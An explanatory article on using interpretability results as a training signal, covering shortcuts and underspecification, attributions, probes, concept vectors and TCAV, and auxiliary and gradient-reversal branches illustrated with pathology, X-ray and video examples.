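# Training deep networks with feedback from interpretability: encouraging desired features and penalising undesired ones

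## What it means to train on an explanation

A neural network learns a task from labelled examples. For each example, the network computes an output, a loss function measures how far that output is from the correct label, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. This procedure does not specify which properties of the input the network should use. Interpretability research tries to find out which ones it does use, normally after training. The result is an explanation, such as a heat map over an X-ray or the finding that a layer's activations reveal the patient's age. Training on an explanation means feeding it back into training so that the network uses the features its developer wants and stops using unwanted ones. A feature here is any property of the input that a person can name, such as the size of cell nuclei, the colour of a tissue stain or the background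 of a photograph. Many researchers call this a "concept".

### Several solutions, one loss

Training labels often fit several solutions equally well. A model with two inputs is enough to show it. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let two features $x_1$ and $x_2$ both equal the label in every training example. A logistic model computes a score $s$ and turns it into a probability:

$$s=w_1x_1+w_2x_2,\qquad p(y=+1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},\qquad \text{loss}=\log\left(1+e^{-ys}\right).$$

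The product $ys$ is the margin. It is positive when the model favours the correct label, and it grows with the model's confidence in that label. Suppose that $x_1$ is the shape of a bird and $x_2$ is the background of the photograph, and that after training the model is given photographs of birds on the wrong background, so $x_2$ flips sign.

| Weights $(w_1, w_2)$ | Training margin | Training loss | Probability of the correct label after $x_2$ flips |
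|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 | 0.018 | 0.50 |
| (4, 0) | 4 | 0.018 | 0.98 |
| (0, 4) | 4 | 0.018 | 0.02 |

Any other pair of weights that adds up to 4 has the same training loss. Testing on new photographs from the same source would not distinguish between these pairs, because the two features agree there as well.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed. On the standard ImageNet test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard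 deviation rose to 2.4 points. They found a similar spread in copies of BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to rate how similar two sentences are. All the copies agreed with human ratings about equally well (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90), but the correlation between a copy's gender associations for professions and the real share of women in those professions ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

A shortcut is an undesired feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used. Grass is a shortcut for recognising cows. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a less obvious case, a classifier that detected pneumonia well in X-ray scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly in scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and to predict pneumonia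 from that hospital's rate of the disease.

Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, breaks such ties systematically. If the two-feature model starts from weights of zero, both weights receive the same gradient at every step, so they grow together and training reaches (2, 2) rather than (4, 0). Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved a more general result in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. When some linear rule separates the classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the direction that gives the largest margin for a given length of the weight vector. The weights (2, 2) reach a margin of 4 with a length of 2.8, whereas (4, 0) needs a length of 4. Gradient descent also gives more weight to stronger signals. If the background enters the model at double strength, as $x_2=2y$, its weight grows twice as fast, and training reaches a margin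 of 4 at weights (0.8, 1.6). Flipping the background then lowers the probability of the correct label to 0.08.

Counterexamples in the training data break the tie. If the background is wrong in 1% of the photographs, the average loss of the (2, 2) model rises to 0.025, while that of the (4, 0) model stays at 0.018. In models with more inputs, this can fail. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model with 300 inputs on 1,000 examples. One input always equalled the label. Another, ten times as strong, agreed with the label in 90% of the examples, and the remaining 298 were noise. The model reached 100% accuracy in training but less than 40% on test data where the strong input agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It had used the strong input to fit the majority of the training examples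 and the noise to fit the exceptions. Puli and colleagues' remedy uses no explanations and instead changes the loss to favour equal margins on all examples. Explanations are therefore one of several ways to make training favour one feature over another, and they suit cases where a person can identify the wrong feature.

### Attributions, probes and directions

A representation is the vector of activations $z=f_\ell(x)$ that layer $\ell$ computes for an input $x$. A gradient is a list of partial derivatives, each giving the rate at which one quantity changes as another changes. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. The same method can compute the gradient of an output with respect to the input or a representation, and this gradient is already a simple explanation of the output.

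An attribution is a score for how much an input part or an internal feature influenced an output. The simplest is the derivative $\partial s/\partial x_i$, and a common variant multiplies it by the value of $x_i$. The derivatives are 2 and 2 for the model with weights (2, 2), and 4 and 0 for the model with weights (4, 0), even though the two models have identical losses on every training example. A developer who knows that $x_2$ is the background can add the term $(\partial s/\partial x_2)^2$ to the loss. This term equals 4 at weights (2, 2) and 0 at weights (4, 0), so the loss is now lower for the second model.

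Attributions are less reliable in deep networks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some methods are insensitive to the model's parameters. Training against such an attribution could improve the heat map without changing the model's behaviour.

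A linear probe is a linear model that researchers train to read a feature from a representation. With $c$ for the feature, it has the form

$$\hat c=g(Wz+b),$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the probe's own parameters and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. The network under study stays fixed. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the example of a network that classifies the sentiment of a text and a probe that reads parts of speech from its activations. A probe can also score well by memorising its training data, and researchers check for this by training the same kind of probe on randomised labels and comparing the two accuracies.

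A concept direction is the direction in a representation along which activations change when a feature is present. One estimate comes from a linear classifier. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* describes collecting, say, photographs of striped objects and a set of random photographs, and training a classifier to separate their activations; *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) defines the "concept activation vector" as the normal to the separating plane. A simpler estimate is the difference of means, the average activation with the feature minus the average without it:

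$$v=\mathbb{E}[z\mid\text{feature present}]-\mathbb{E}[z\mid\text{feature absent}].$$

These estimates can differ. Imagine a representation with two coordinates, $z_1=c+n$ and $z_2=n$, where $c$ is the feature ($+1$ or $-1$) and $n$ is unrelated noise. Changing the feature moves only $z_1$, and the difference of means correctly points along $(1,0)$. But the best detector computes $z_1-z_2$ to cancel the noise, so a probe points along $(1,-1)$. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, argue for this reason that a developer who wants to limit the use of a feature should prefer the difference of means, provided that other factors are controlled.

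That proviso matters because $x_1$ and $x_2$ always agree in the bird data above, so the difference of means for the background is $(2,2)$, which mixes bird with background. To isolate the background, the developer needs some images in which the background changes and the bird does not. These images don't need species labels, but they must come from outside the training set, which lacks the information they carry.

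### Encoding and reliance

A model encodes a feature if a probe can read the feature from the representation, and relies on it if changing the feature changes the output. For example, a probe may be able to read an applicant's gender from the activations of a network that scores résumés, since names and past activities correlate with gender. This alone harms nobody, but the score must not depend on gender. For a linear score $s=\langle w,z\rangle+b$ with activations $z$ and a gender direction $v$, moving $z$ along $v$ leaves the score unchanged if $\langle w,v\rangle=0$, even if a probe can easily read gender from $z$. Fel and colleagues suggest testing for reliance by replacing one applicant's gender coordinate with another's and checking whether the score changes. The test's reliability depends on the choice of direction, because the swap has to change gender and leave the rest of the résumé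 intact.

A language model can encode a property without using it, but researchers used to take a successful probe as a sign that the model used what the probe had found. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested this inference by removing a property from the representation and measuring the change in the model's predictions. It found that high probe accuracy did not imply that the model used the property for its main task. Belinkov recounts a related experiment in which a probe could learn to predict a property that was useless for the training task. Nor does an unchanged prediction after removal show that the model ignores the property. Barez and colleagues point out that the model may hold a redundant copy of the information or reach the same answer by another route.

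The distinction between encoding a feature and using it matters when choosing a training objective. Erasing gender from the screener's representation is a stronger requirement than making the score independent of gender. It also prevents an auditor from checking the representation for gender, and may remove useful information. Sometimes a model needs to encode a feature, as when a language model has to recognise a harmful request in order to refuse it.

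### From explanation to training signal

An explanation made after training changes nothing by itself. The weights are the same before and after someone looks at the heat map. Gao, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Going Beyond XAI*, a survey of training methods that use explanations, observe that most research on explainable AI has dealt with how to generate explanations and much less with how to adjust the model when an explanation looks wrong. They write the general remedy as a sum in which the usual task loss gains a second term that scores the explanation:

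$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{explanation}},$$

with $\alpha$ setting how much the explanation counts (they also allow a further term for general properties such as sparsity).

Feedback can also enter training outside the loss. A developer can change the data, for example by adding photographs of waterbirds on land or filtering out examples that teach the shortcut. A developer can also add outputs that make the network predict a desired feature alongside the label, so the shared layers adapt to both predictions. Another option is to edit the representation directly by deleting a concept direction during training. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from a numerical reward for what it produces, a detector that reads the model's activations can supply part of the reward. Barez and colleagues describe a full cycle of monitoring a model during training, intervening when a measurement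 leaves its acceptable range, and evaluating again. They know of no published system that runs the whole cycle at scale, though studies have demonstrated the individual steps.

Adversarial learning here means training the network against an extra output branch that learns to predict an unwanted feature, such as stain colour, from the shared representation. A reversed gradient from that branch trains the shared layers to make the feature harder to predict. In much of machine learning, "adversarial" instead refers to attacks, in which changes to an image too small for a person to see cause a classifier to fail, and adversarial training usually means training on such images. Making stain colour harder for the branch to predict does not imply any resistance to these attacks.

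The techniques behind this kind of training predate the current interest in interpretability. Extra outputs go back to multi-task learning. *Strategies for Conceptual Change in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grachten and Cancino Chacón, 2015) recounts Caruana's 1997 finding that a network learning to steer a vehicle from camera images did better when it also learned to predict the borders of the road. Domain-adversarial training, in 2016, used an extra output to remove information instead. It trained the shared layers so that a branch could not tell which of two data sources an input came from, in the hope that a classifier trained on one source would then work on the other. In both methods a person picked the feature in advance, and the loss included no explanation of the model. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) added an explanation to the loss by penalising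 a classifier's input gradients in regions that an annotator had marked as irrelevant. They tested this on small colour images that either of two rules could classify perfectly. Ordinary training consistently found the same rule, but when they applied the penalty to the pixels behind that rule, the network learned the other one.

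## Deciding which features to encourage and which to discourage

To train on explanations, a developer needs lists of desired and undesired features. Some entries come from existing knowledge of the subject and the data, and others from training a model in the ordinary way and examining which features it uses.

### Prior knowledge

Diagnostic guidelines can supply desired features. Pathologists grade breast cancer with the Nottingham system, which considers how well the tumour cells still form gland-like tubes, how much their nuclei vary in size and appearance, and how many cells are dividing. In *Guiding CNNs towards Relevant Concepts by Multi-task and Adversarial Learning*, Graziani, Otálora and colleagues (2020) expressed criteria like these as numbers that software can extract from an image, such as the area of the nuclei, and used them as training targets for a tumour classifier. They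 chose the undesired feature, stain colour, from knowledge of laboratories. Pathologists stain tissue to make its structure visible, and the colours differ between hospitals because of the chemical mixture, the temperature and other conditions. They used the hospital's identity, which is often available in the image's metadata, as a proxy for the stain.

A criterion also has to be visible in the model's input. A later version of the work, *Learning Interpretable Microscopic Features of Tumor by Multi-task Adversarial CNNs Improves Generalization* (2020), kept only criteria about nuclei, because the classifier saw small patches at the highest magnification. The choice was also informed by earlier tests of which features a trained network used.

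### Diagnosing a trained model

Guidelines don't list the accidents of a particular dataset. Heatmaps can reveal some of them, but inspecting thousands of heatmaps one by one is slow. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, automated part of the work with a method they call spectral relevance analysis. It begins by computing a heatmap for every image of a class. The heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network. If $z_{ij}$ is what neuron $i$ contributed to neuron $j$ in the next layer, then neuron $i$ receives the relevance

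$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}R_j,$$

so each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, and the scores of all pixels add up to the output. The method then shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and groups similar ones by spectral clustering. Large gaps between successive eigenvalues in that clustering indicate well-separated groups, which a person inspects.

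Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this to a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The classifier used Fisher vectors, which don't involve a neural network. Its heatmaps for "horse" fell into four groups: a horse and rider, a source tag in upright photographs, a source tag in wide photographs, and hurdles or other riding equipment. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried the tag. Cutting it out weakened the prediction, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse", which confirms that the classifier relied on it. The analysis also showed that a neural network trained on the same photographs used padding at the image borders to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers had added the padding because the network needed square inputs, and in aeroplane photographs it was mostly plain blue. They had missed this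 shortcut when they inspected heatmaps of all 20 classes by hand.

Clustering separates a model's strategies but does not show which ones are undesired. Someone still has to decide, for example, whether it is acceptable for the model to use hurdles as evidence of a horse.

Concept testing works in the opposite order. A person names a feature, and the test measures whether the output depends on it. The procedure in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* has four steps:

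1. Fit a concept activation vector $v$ to the activations $z$ of layer $\ell$ and scale it to length 1. For some concepts, 30 images from a search engine were enough.
2. For each image $x$ of class $k$, compute how fast the class score $h_k$ changes as the activations move along $v$:

$$S_k(x)=\nabla h_k(z)\cdot v=\lim_{\epsilon\to0}\frac{h_k(z+\epsilon v)-h_k(z)}{\epsilon}.$$

3. Compute the TCAV score (from "testing with concept activation vectors"), the fraction of the class's images for which $S_k(x)$ is positive.
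4. Repeat with new random images for comparison, typically 500 times, and discard the concept unless the scores differ significantly from 0.5.

The researchers checked this on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them. They trained four networks with captions of varying reliability, then measured each network's accuracy on photographs without captions to see how much it depended on the picture. The TCAV scores closely matched those results. But when 50 people saw heatmaps from two of the networks, they were right only 52% of the time about whether the picture or the caption mattered more, which is about what guessing would give.

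They also tested a classifier that grades diabetic eye disease and often rated mild cases as moderate. Concept testing showed that aneurysms typical of a higher grade raised its score for the mild grade. The doctor who advised them said she would like to reduce the weight the model gives these aneurysms for that grade. The same feature can be undesired for one class and desired for another.

The TCAV score uses only the sign of the influence, so it is a limited measure of how much a model relies on a feature. In the two-feature bird model, the influence of the background is its weight $w_2$. Weights of (2, 2) and (3.99, 0.01) both give the background the highest possible score of 1, although the second model barely uses it. *α-TCAV* (2026) notes that counting each influence as 0 or 1 can also give the score a large variance, which may persist with more data. The vectors can be faulty too.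 *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes vectors that have different effects at different layers, mix two concepts, or depend on where in the image the concept appears. If a developer penalises a vector that mixes two concepts, the model may lose a desired feature along with the undesired one.

Many medical features are matters of degree, so sorting images into "present" and "absent" loses information. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2019), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, instead fitted a linear regression that predicts a measurement, such as nuclei area, from the activations. Its coefficients form the regression concept vector, and the derivative of the output along that vector gives the influence as before. They summarised the influences over many images with the score

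$$Br=R^2\times\frac{\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma},$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the measurement's variation that the regression explains, and $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the influences. They then scaled the scores so that the largest had an absolute value of 1. The factor $R^2$ concerns encoding and the ratio concerns reliance. Multiplying every influence by ten leaves $Br$ unchanged, so it measures how consistent an influence is rather than how large.

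Graziani and colleagues tested six measurements of nuclei on a tumour classifier. Texture contrast pushed the output towards "tumour" ($Br$ of 0.25, TCAV score of 0.75). Texture correlation, which is high when neighbouring pixels have related brightness, pushed it strongly the other way ($Br$ of −1, TCAV score of 0.1). For the Euler number, a measure of shape, the regression was so unstable that its vector may have been a random direction. Its $Br$ was near zero with a p-value of 1.0, but its TCAV score had a p-value of 0.01 and could have been mistaken for a real effect.

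### Misleading predictors and useful suspects

A feature can predict the label accurately and still be dangerous to use. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One of the project's systems produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used the pattern to decide whom to send home would have put these patients in danger.

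Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset, they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random survivor.) The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients, because although they knew several ways to correct the asthma problem in a neural network, they couldn't tell what similar patterns it had learned. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used data on 14,199 patients from the same project to train a model that shows the effect of each feature as a graph. The asthma pattern appeared again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk. Caruana's team suspects that these patients, like those with asthma, received earlier or more aggressive care.

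More data of the same kind would only confirm the asthma pattern, because the labels record what happened to patients after treatment, while the hospital needs to know what would happen without it. Whether the feature is undesired therefore depends on the model's purpose. In the slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana calls the original model correct for actuarial use but in need of repair before it guides treatment. Discouraging the feature would only partly repair the model, because a model that ignores asthma gives these patients the same risk as otherwise similar patients, when their risk without hospital care is much higher. With Caruana and colleagues' model, an expert can make a better correction by redrawing the graph so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

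The reverse error is to discourage a feature that carries real information about the label. Su and colleagues (described in the next part) asked people whether various actions require a particular setting. Breakdancing doesn't require a stage, but ice swimming requires a body of water, so a video model that cannot recognise water has lost evidence it should use to identify ice swimming.

A feature that is rightly discouraged can still correlate with the label. In the training data of *Learning Interpretable Microscopic Features of Tumor*, about 21% of the patches from one hospital showed tumour, against about 6% from another. With equal numbers of patches from both, nearly four in five tumour patches would come from the first hospital. Any representation that separates tumour from healthy tissue would then contain some information about the hospital, so training that removed all such information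 would also impair tumour detection.

### Necessary condition analysis

*Identifying Auxiliary or Adversarial Tasks Using Necessary Condition Analysis* (Su, Kwong and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule for choosing which features to encourage and which to discourage. A feature is necessary for a label if the label never occurs without it. Predicting necessary features becomes an auxiliary task, which the network learns to do well. Predicting features that merely accompany the label becomes an adversarial task, and training makes those features harder to predict from the shared representation. For example, a violin is necessary for playing the violin, but a casino isn't necessary for playing blackjack, even though many videos of blackjack show one.

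They applied the rule to Holistic Video Understanding, a collection of 572,000 clips with labels for actions, scenes and objects. For each action, they found the object that most often accompanied it and counted how often the action occurred without that object. They did the same for scenes. To allow for labelling errors, they counted a feature as necessary if the exceptions stayed below a threshold. At every threshold they tried, more actions had a necessary object than a necessary scene. Three participants also judged pairings of actions with objects or scenes. By their judgements, 98.9% of actions require an object and only 8.02% require a scene. They therefore made object recognition the auxiliary task and scene recognition the adversarial one.

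They tested the result on the original split of the data and on two "scene-invariant" splits, whose test clips pair actions with scenes they never appear with in training. The table gives the percentage accuracy of action recognition for the larger of their two networks.

| Training tasks | Original split | Scene-invariant split 1 | Scene-invariant split 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action only | 52.63 | 36.86 | 45.12 |
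| Action, scene encouraged | 52.25 | 37.20 | 44.73 |
| Action, scene discouraged | 52.12 | 38.52 | 47.12 |
| Action, scene discouraged, object encouraged | 53.17 | 39.53 | 48.44 |

Discouraging scene features by itself improved results on the scene-invariant splits but lowered the score by half a point on the original split, where scenes still predict actions. Adding the object task more than made up for this loss. The small gain on the original split probably does not come from ignoring scenes, because on that split the final network's features were slightly more correlated with the scene labels than the action-only network's were (0.346 against 0.333, on a scale where 0 means independence).

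Counting can mistake a shortcut for a necessary feature when the shortcut holds in every training example. If every waterbird in the training photographs is on water, the count of waterbirds without water is zero, and the rule classifies water as necessary. Asking people whether a waterbird could appear elsewhere avoids the mistake, since their knowledge doesn't come from the dataset. The rule also treats all features of one type the same way, so Su and colleagues discouraged scenes even for the 8% of actions that require one.

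### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

Concept testing and necessary condition analysis both start from features that someone has thought of. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examined what happens when nobody has thought of the right feature. The researchers planted shortcuts (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and tied each shortcut to one class. They counted a model as reliant on a shortcut if adding it to images that the model had assigned to other classes moved more than 85% of them into the tied class.

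In images containing the tag, heatmaps highlighted it both for models that relied on it and for models that ignored it. On the dog photographs, the similarity to an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag ranged from 0.71 to 0.88 for reliant models, depending on the heatmap method, and from 0.73 to 0.81 for normal ones. Concept testing gave fewer false alarms and found the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it was less reliable at detecting the blur. When they tested only other concepts, the scores of reliant and normal models were similar.

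They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Among people who had not been warned about shortcuts, the median rating of a model that relied on one was 3 with any of the three types of explanation and 4 with none. Among those who had been warned, people who saw concept tests rejected the model, with a median rating of 2, while the median was still 3 for people who saw the other explanations.

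Spectral relevance analysis did find an unsuspected shortcut, the blue padding in aeroplane images, but the conditions were easier than in Adebayo and colleagues' hardest test. The aeroplane images contained the padding in a distinct place, whereas that test used only images without the shortcut. Clustering heatmaps may also fail on a blur or a stain colour that covers the whole image, because the heatmaps may not differ in where they are bright. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score explanations and argues that some of them may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts after all. More recent work uses a language-model agent to search for shortcuts, and the agent found that a classifier was using chest drains in X-rays.

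### What each training method needs

Once a developer has listed a feature to encourage or discourage, the choice of training method depends partly on what information about it they can obtain. Extra outputs need a value of the feature for every example used to train them. Software can sometimes supply these values, for instance by outlining and counting nuclei, but Graziani and colleagues note that this won't work for every feature. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes curating concept labels as the extra work required for explanations that clinicians can audit. Masks can be unreliable because, as Gao and colleagues point out, annotators who draw coarse outlines can leave out important parts of an object or include irrelevant ones. Finding a concept direction requires far fewer examples.

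| Training method | What the developer supplies | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Extra output that predicts a desired feature | A value of the feature for each example | Some features have no automatic measurement |
| Extra output with a reversed gradient, for an undesired feature | A value of the feature for each example, often from metadata | The available record may be only a proxy, as hospital is for stain |
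| Penalty on marked input regions | A mask for each image that the penalty covers | Annotators draw imprecise masks, and some features have no location |
| Interactive training | A user's corrections to individual explanations | The user has to notice the error |
| Penalising or removing a concept direction | A few contrasting examples, with and without the feature | Other differences between the examples distort the direction |

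## Adding prediction tasks for desired and undesired features

If a developer has a value for each feature in each image, the network can learn to predict those values alongside the label. Graziani and colleagues built their tumour classifier this way. A large shared encoder turns an image into a representation, and several small branches make predictions from it.

### One encoder, several branches

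An image patch passes through the network in four steps:

1. The convolutional layers of Inception V3, an existing image classifier, turn the patch into a set of feature maps.
2. The network averages each map over the whole patch and passes the averages through three fully connected layers. The result is the shared representation.
3. The main branch, a single node, turns the representation into a probability of tumour.
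4. One linear branch per extra feature reads the same representation. A measurement such as nuclei area needs one node. A category such as the hospital needs one node per hospital, and a softmax turns their scores into probabilities.

The extra branches have the same form as linear probes, but their gradients also update the encoder. They add few parameters. Graziani and colleagues counted 2,049 per branch, or 0.008% of Inception V3, in the first version of the network, where the branches read the averaged feature maps directly. Because the features are outputs, nobody has to measure them in new images after training.

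Let $\theta_f$ be the encoder's weights, $\theta_y$ those of the main branch and $\theta_k$ those of extra branch $k$. With $K$ extra branches, and a bar for the average of a loss over the images, the objective is the weighted sum

$$E=\lambda_m\bar L_y(\theta_f,\theta_y)+\lambda_1\bar L_1(\theta_f,\theta_1)+\dots+\lambda_K\bar L_K(\theta_f,\theta_K).$$

The positive numbers $\lambda_m$ and $\lambda_k$ set how much each task counts. The averages for the extra branches can cover more images than the average for the main task, because the extra branches don't need tumour labels. They may even include the test images, although these are then no longer wholly new to the network when it is tested.

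With a learning rate $\eta$, the three update rules are

$$\theta_f\leftarrow\theta_f-\eta\left(\lambda_m\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial\theta_f}+\sum_{k}\alpha_k\lambda_k\frac{\partial L_k}{\partial\theta_f}\right),$$

$$\theta_y\leftarrow\theta_y-\eta\lambda_m\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial\theta_y},\qquad \theta_k\leftarrow\theta_k-\eta\lambda_k\frac{\partial L_k}{\partial\theta_k}.$$

The developer sets $\alpha_k=+1$ for a desired feature, which makes branch $k$ an auxiliary branch, and $\alpha_k=-1$ for an undesired one, which makes it an adversarial branch. The sign $\alpha_k$ appears only in the encoder's update rule, so an adversarial branch's own weights learn to predict the undesired feature as well as they can, while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail. If the sign also applied to the branch's weights, the branch could raise its loss by giving wrong answers, and the feature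 could stay in the representation.

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) introduced this technique, called gradient reversal, in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. They placed an extra layer between the encoder and the branch. The layer leaves the representation unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −1 on the backward pass, so standard training software can run all three updates at once.

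For example, an encoder could have one weight for a core feature, such as the shape of the nuclei, and one for the stain, with every $\lambda$ set to 1 and a learning rate of 0.1.

| | Core weight | Stain weight |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient from the main branch | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gradient from an auxiliary branch for the core feature | −0.3 | 0 |
| Gradient from an adversarial branch for the stain, before reversal | 0 | −0.6 |
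| Sum after reversal | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| Change in the weight | +0.08 | −0.01 |

The main task alone would raise both weights by 0.05. The auxiliary branch makes the core weight rise more, and the adversarial branch makes the stain weight fall slightly instead of rising. The outcome depends on the size of the gradients as well as their signs. With an adversarial gradient of −0.4, the stain weight would still rise by 0.01, because the reversed branch would lower it by only 0.04.

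### How much each task should count

Setting every $\lambda$ to 1 is simplest, but a squared error and a classification loss can differ greatly in size, and the larger one may dominate the encoder's update. Learning the $\lambda$ values directly doesn't work because all the losses are positive, so training can lower the sum by shrinking every $\lambda$ to zero.

Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, derived weights from a statistical model. They treated each measurement as the network's prediction plus Gaussian noise, with a variance $\sigma^2$ that training also learns. For two regression tasks, the negative log-likelihood is, up to constants,

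$$\frac{1}{2\sigma_1^2}L_1+\frac{1}{2\sigma_2^2}L_2+\log\sigma_1+\log\sigma_2.$$

A noisier task gets less weight, and the logarithms stop the variances from growing without limit. Each task needs its own $\sigma$. Graziani and colleagues write $\sigma_1$ in both fractions, which must be a slip, since $\sigma_2$ would then appear only in its logarithm. For a classification task, Kendall and colleagues use the weight $1/\sigma^2$ instead of $1/(2\sigma^2)$, and the formula is an approximation.

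Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma^2$ to zero gives the best variance for a regression task:

$$-\frac{L}{2\sigma^4}+\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad\sigma^2=L,\qquad\text{weight}=\frac{1}{2L}.$$

For classification, the best variance is $2L$, and the weight is again $1/(2L)$. In one of Graziani and colleagues' networks, the loss of the branch that predicts the number of nuclei fell from 0.46 to 0.17 during training, so its ideal weight rose from about 1.1 to 2.9. Substituting the best variance into the formula gives $\tfrac12\log L$ plus a constant, so a 10% reduction in loss lowers the objective by the same amount for every task, whatever its units. *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) uses this kind of closed-form solution instead of learning $\sigma$.

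Kendall and colleagues tested the method on a network that labels each pixel of a street scene and estimates its depth. The depth error was 0.640 pixels when the network learned depth alone, 0.573 with the best fixed weights they tried and 0.533 with learned weights. In Graziani and colleagues' comparison, the AUC on data from a hospital not used in training ranged from 0.49 to 0.88 across combinations of branches with equal weights, and from 0.83 to 0.89 with uncertainty weights. *TRACE* (2026), a model for heart recordings, applies the method to two losses that differ about a hundredfold, one between 0.02 and 0.05 and the other between 4 and 8.

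A reversed branch is an odd fit for this scheme, because its loss is supposed to grow, and the weight $1/(2L)$ falls as it does. Suppose a branch must tell two hospitals apart and gives the correct one probability $p$ on every image. Its loss is $-\log p$, and the gradient with respect to the branch's score has size $1-p$. The encoder receives this gradient, reversed and multiplied by the weight.

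| Probability of the correct hospital | Branch loss | Push on the encoder, equal weights | Weight $1/(2L)$ | Push on the encoder, uncertainty weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

With equal weights, the pressure to remove the feature is almost zero when the branch can easily predict the hospital and strongest when the branch is already wrong. Uncertainty weights do the opposite, which better suits the goal of removal. They also keep a reversed branch with a very large loss from overwhelming the main task. However, the pressure weakens as the branch starts to fail. These figures assume that $\sigma$ keeps up with the loss, but a learned $\sigma$ may lag behind.

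Kendall and colleagues' statistical argument doesn't cover a reversed branch, because they derived the formula for a network in which every weight changes to make the data more probable, and a reversed branch changes the encoder in the opposite direction. The reversal also must not apply to $\sigma$. If it applied to the whole weighted loss, the term would become $-L/(2\sigma^2)+\log\sigma$, which training could lower without limit by shrinking $\sigma$.

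### Earlier and related designs

Graziani and colleagues' architecture combines two older ideas, multi-task learning and adversarial training. In multi-task learning, which Caruana described in 1997, a network may have several equally good solutions for its main task, and an auxiliary task favours those that serve both tasks. Graziani and colleagues add a task that disfavours some of the solutions. Ganin and colleagues had earlier used an adversarial branch, with the source of the data as the undesired feature. In one test, they trained a classifier on reviews of one type of product, such as books, and applied it to another, such as kitchen appliances. The adversarial branch raised accuracy in nine of twelve pairings and lowered it in two, usually by less than one percentage point.

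Fuchs, Groth and colleagues (2018), in *Scrutinizing and De-Biasing Intuitive Physics with Neural Stethoscopes*, use one framework to encourage features, penalise them or simply probe for them. They add a branch, the "stethoscope", and multiply its gradient by $\lambda$ before passing it to the encoder. The branch is a probe when $\lambda=0$, auxiliary when $\lambda>0$ and adversarial when $\lambda<0$.

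They tested the method on images of block towers, where the task was to predict whether a tower would fall. The shortcut was local stability, meaning whether each block would balance on the one below it if nothing were on top of it. Local stability matched the right answer in "easy" images and contradicted it in "hard" ones. A network trained on easy images classified 66% of hard images correctly, and an adversarial branch for local stability raised this to 88%. An auxiliary branch for the same feature made the network worse on hard images. In a separate experiment, a network trained only on hard images reached 51% accuracy on a mixed test set. An auxiliary branch that predicted where a tower would give way raised this to 90%.

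In these tests, Fuchs and colleagues trained the adversarial branch on hard images as well as easy ones, using labels for local stability but not for whether the tower fell. This gave the branch some extra information that the main training set lacked about what towers look like when local and overall stability differ.

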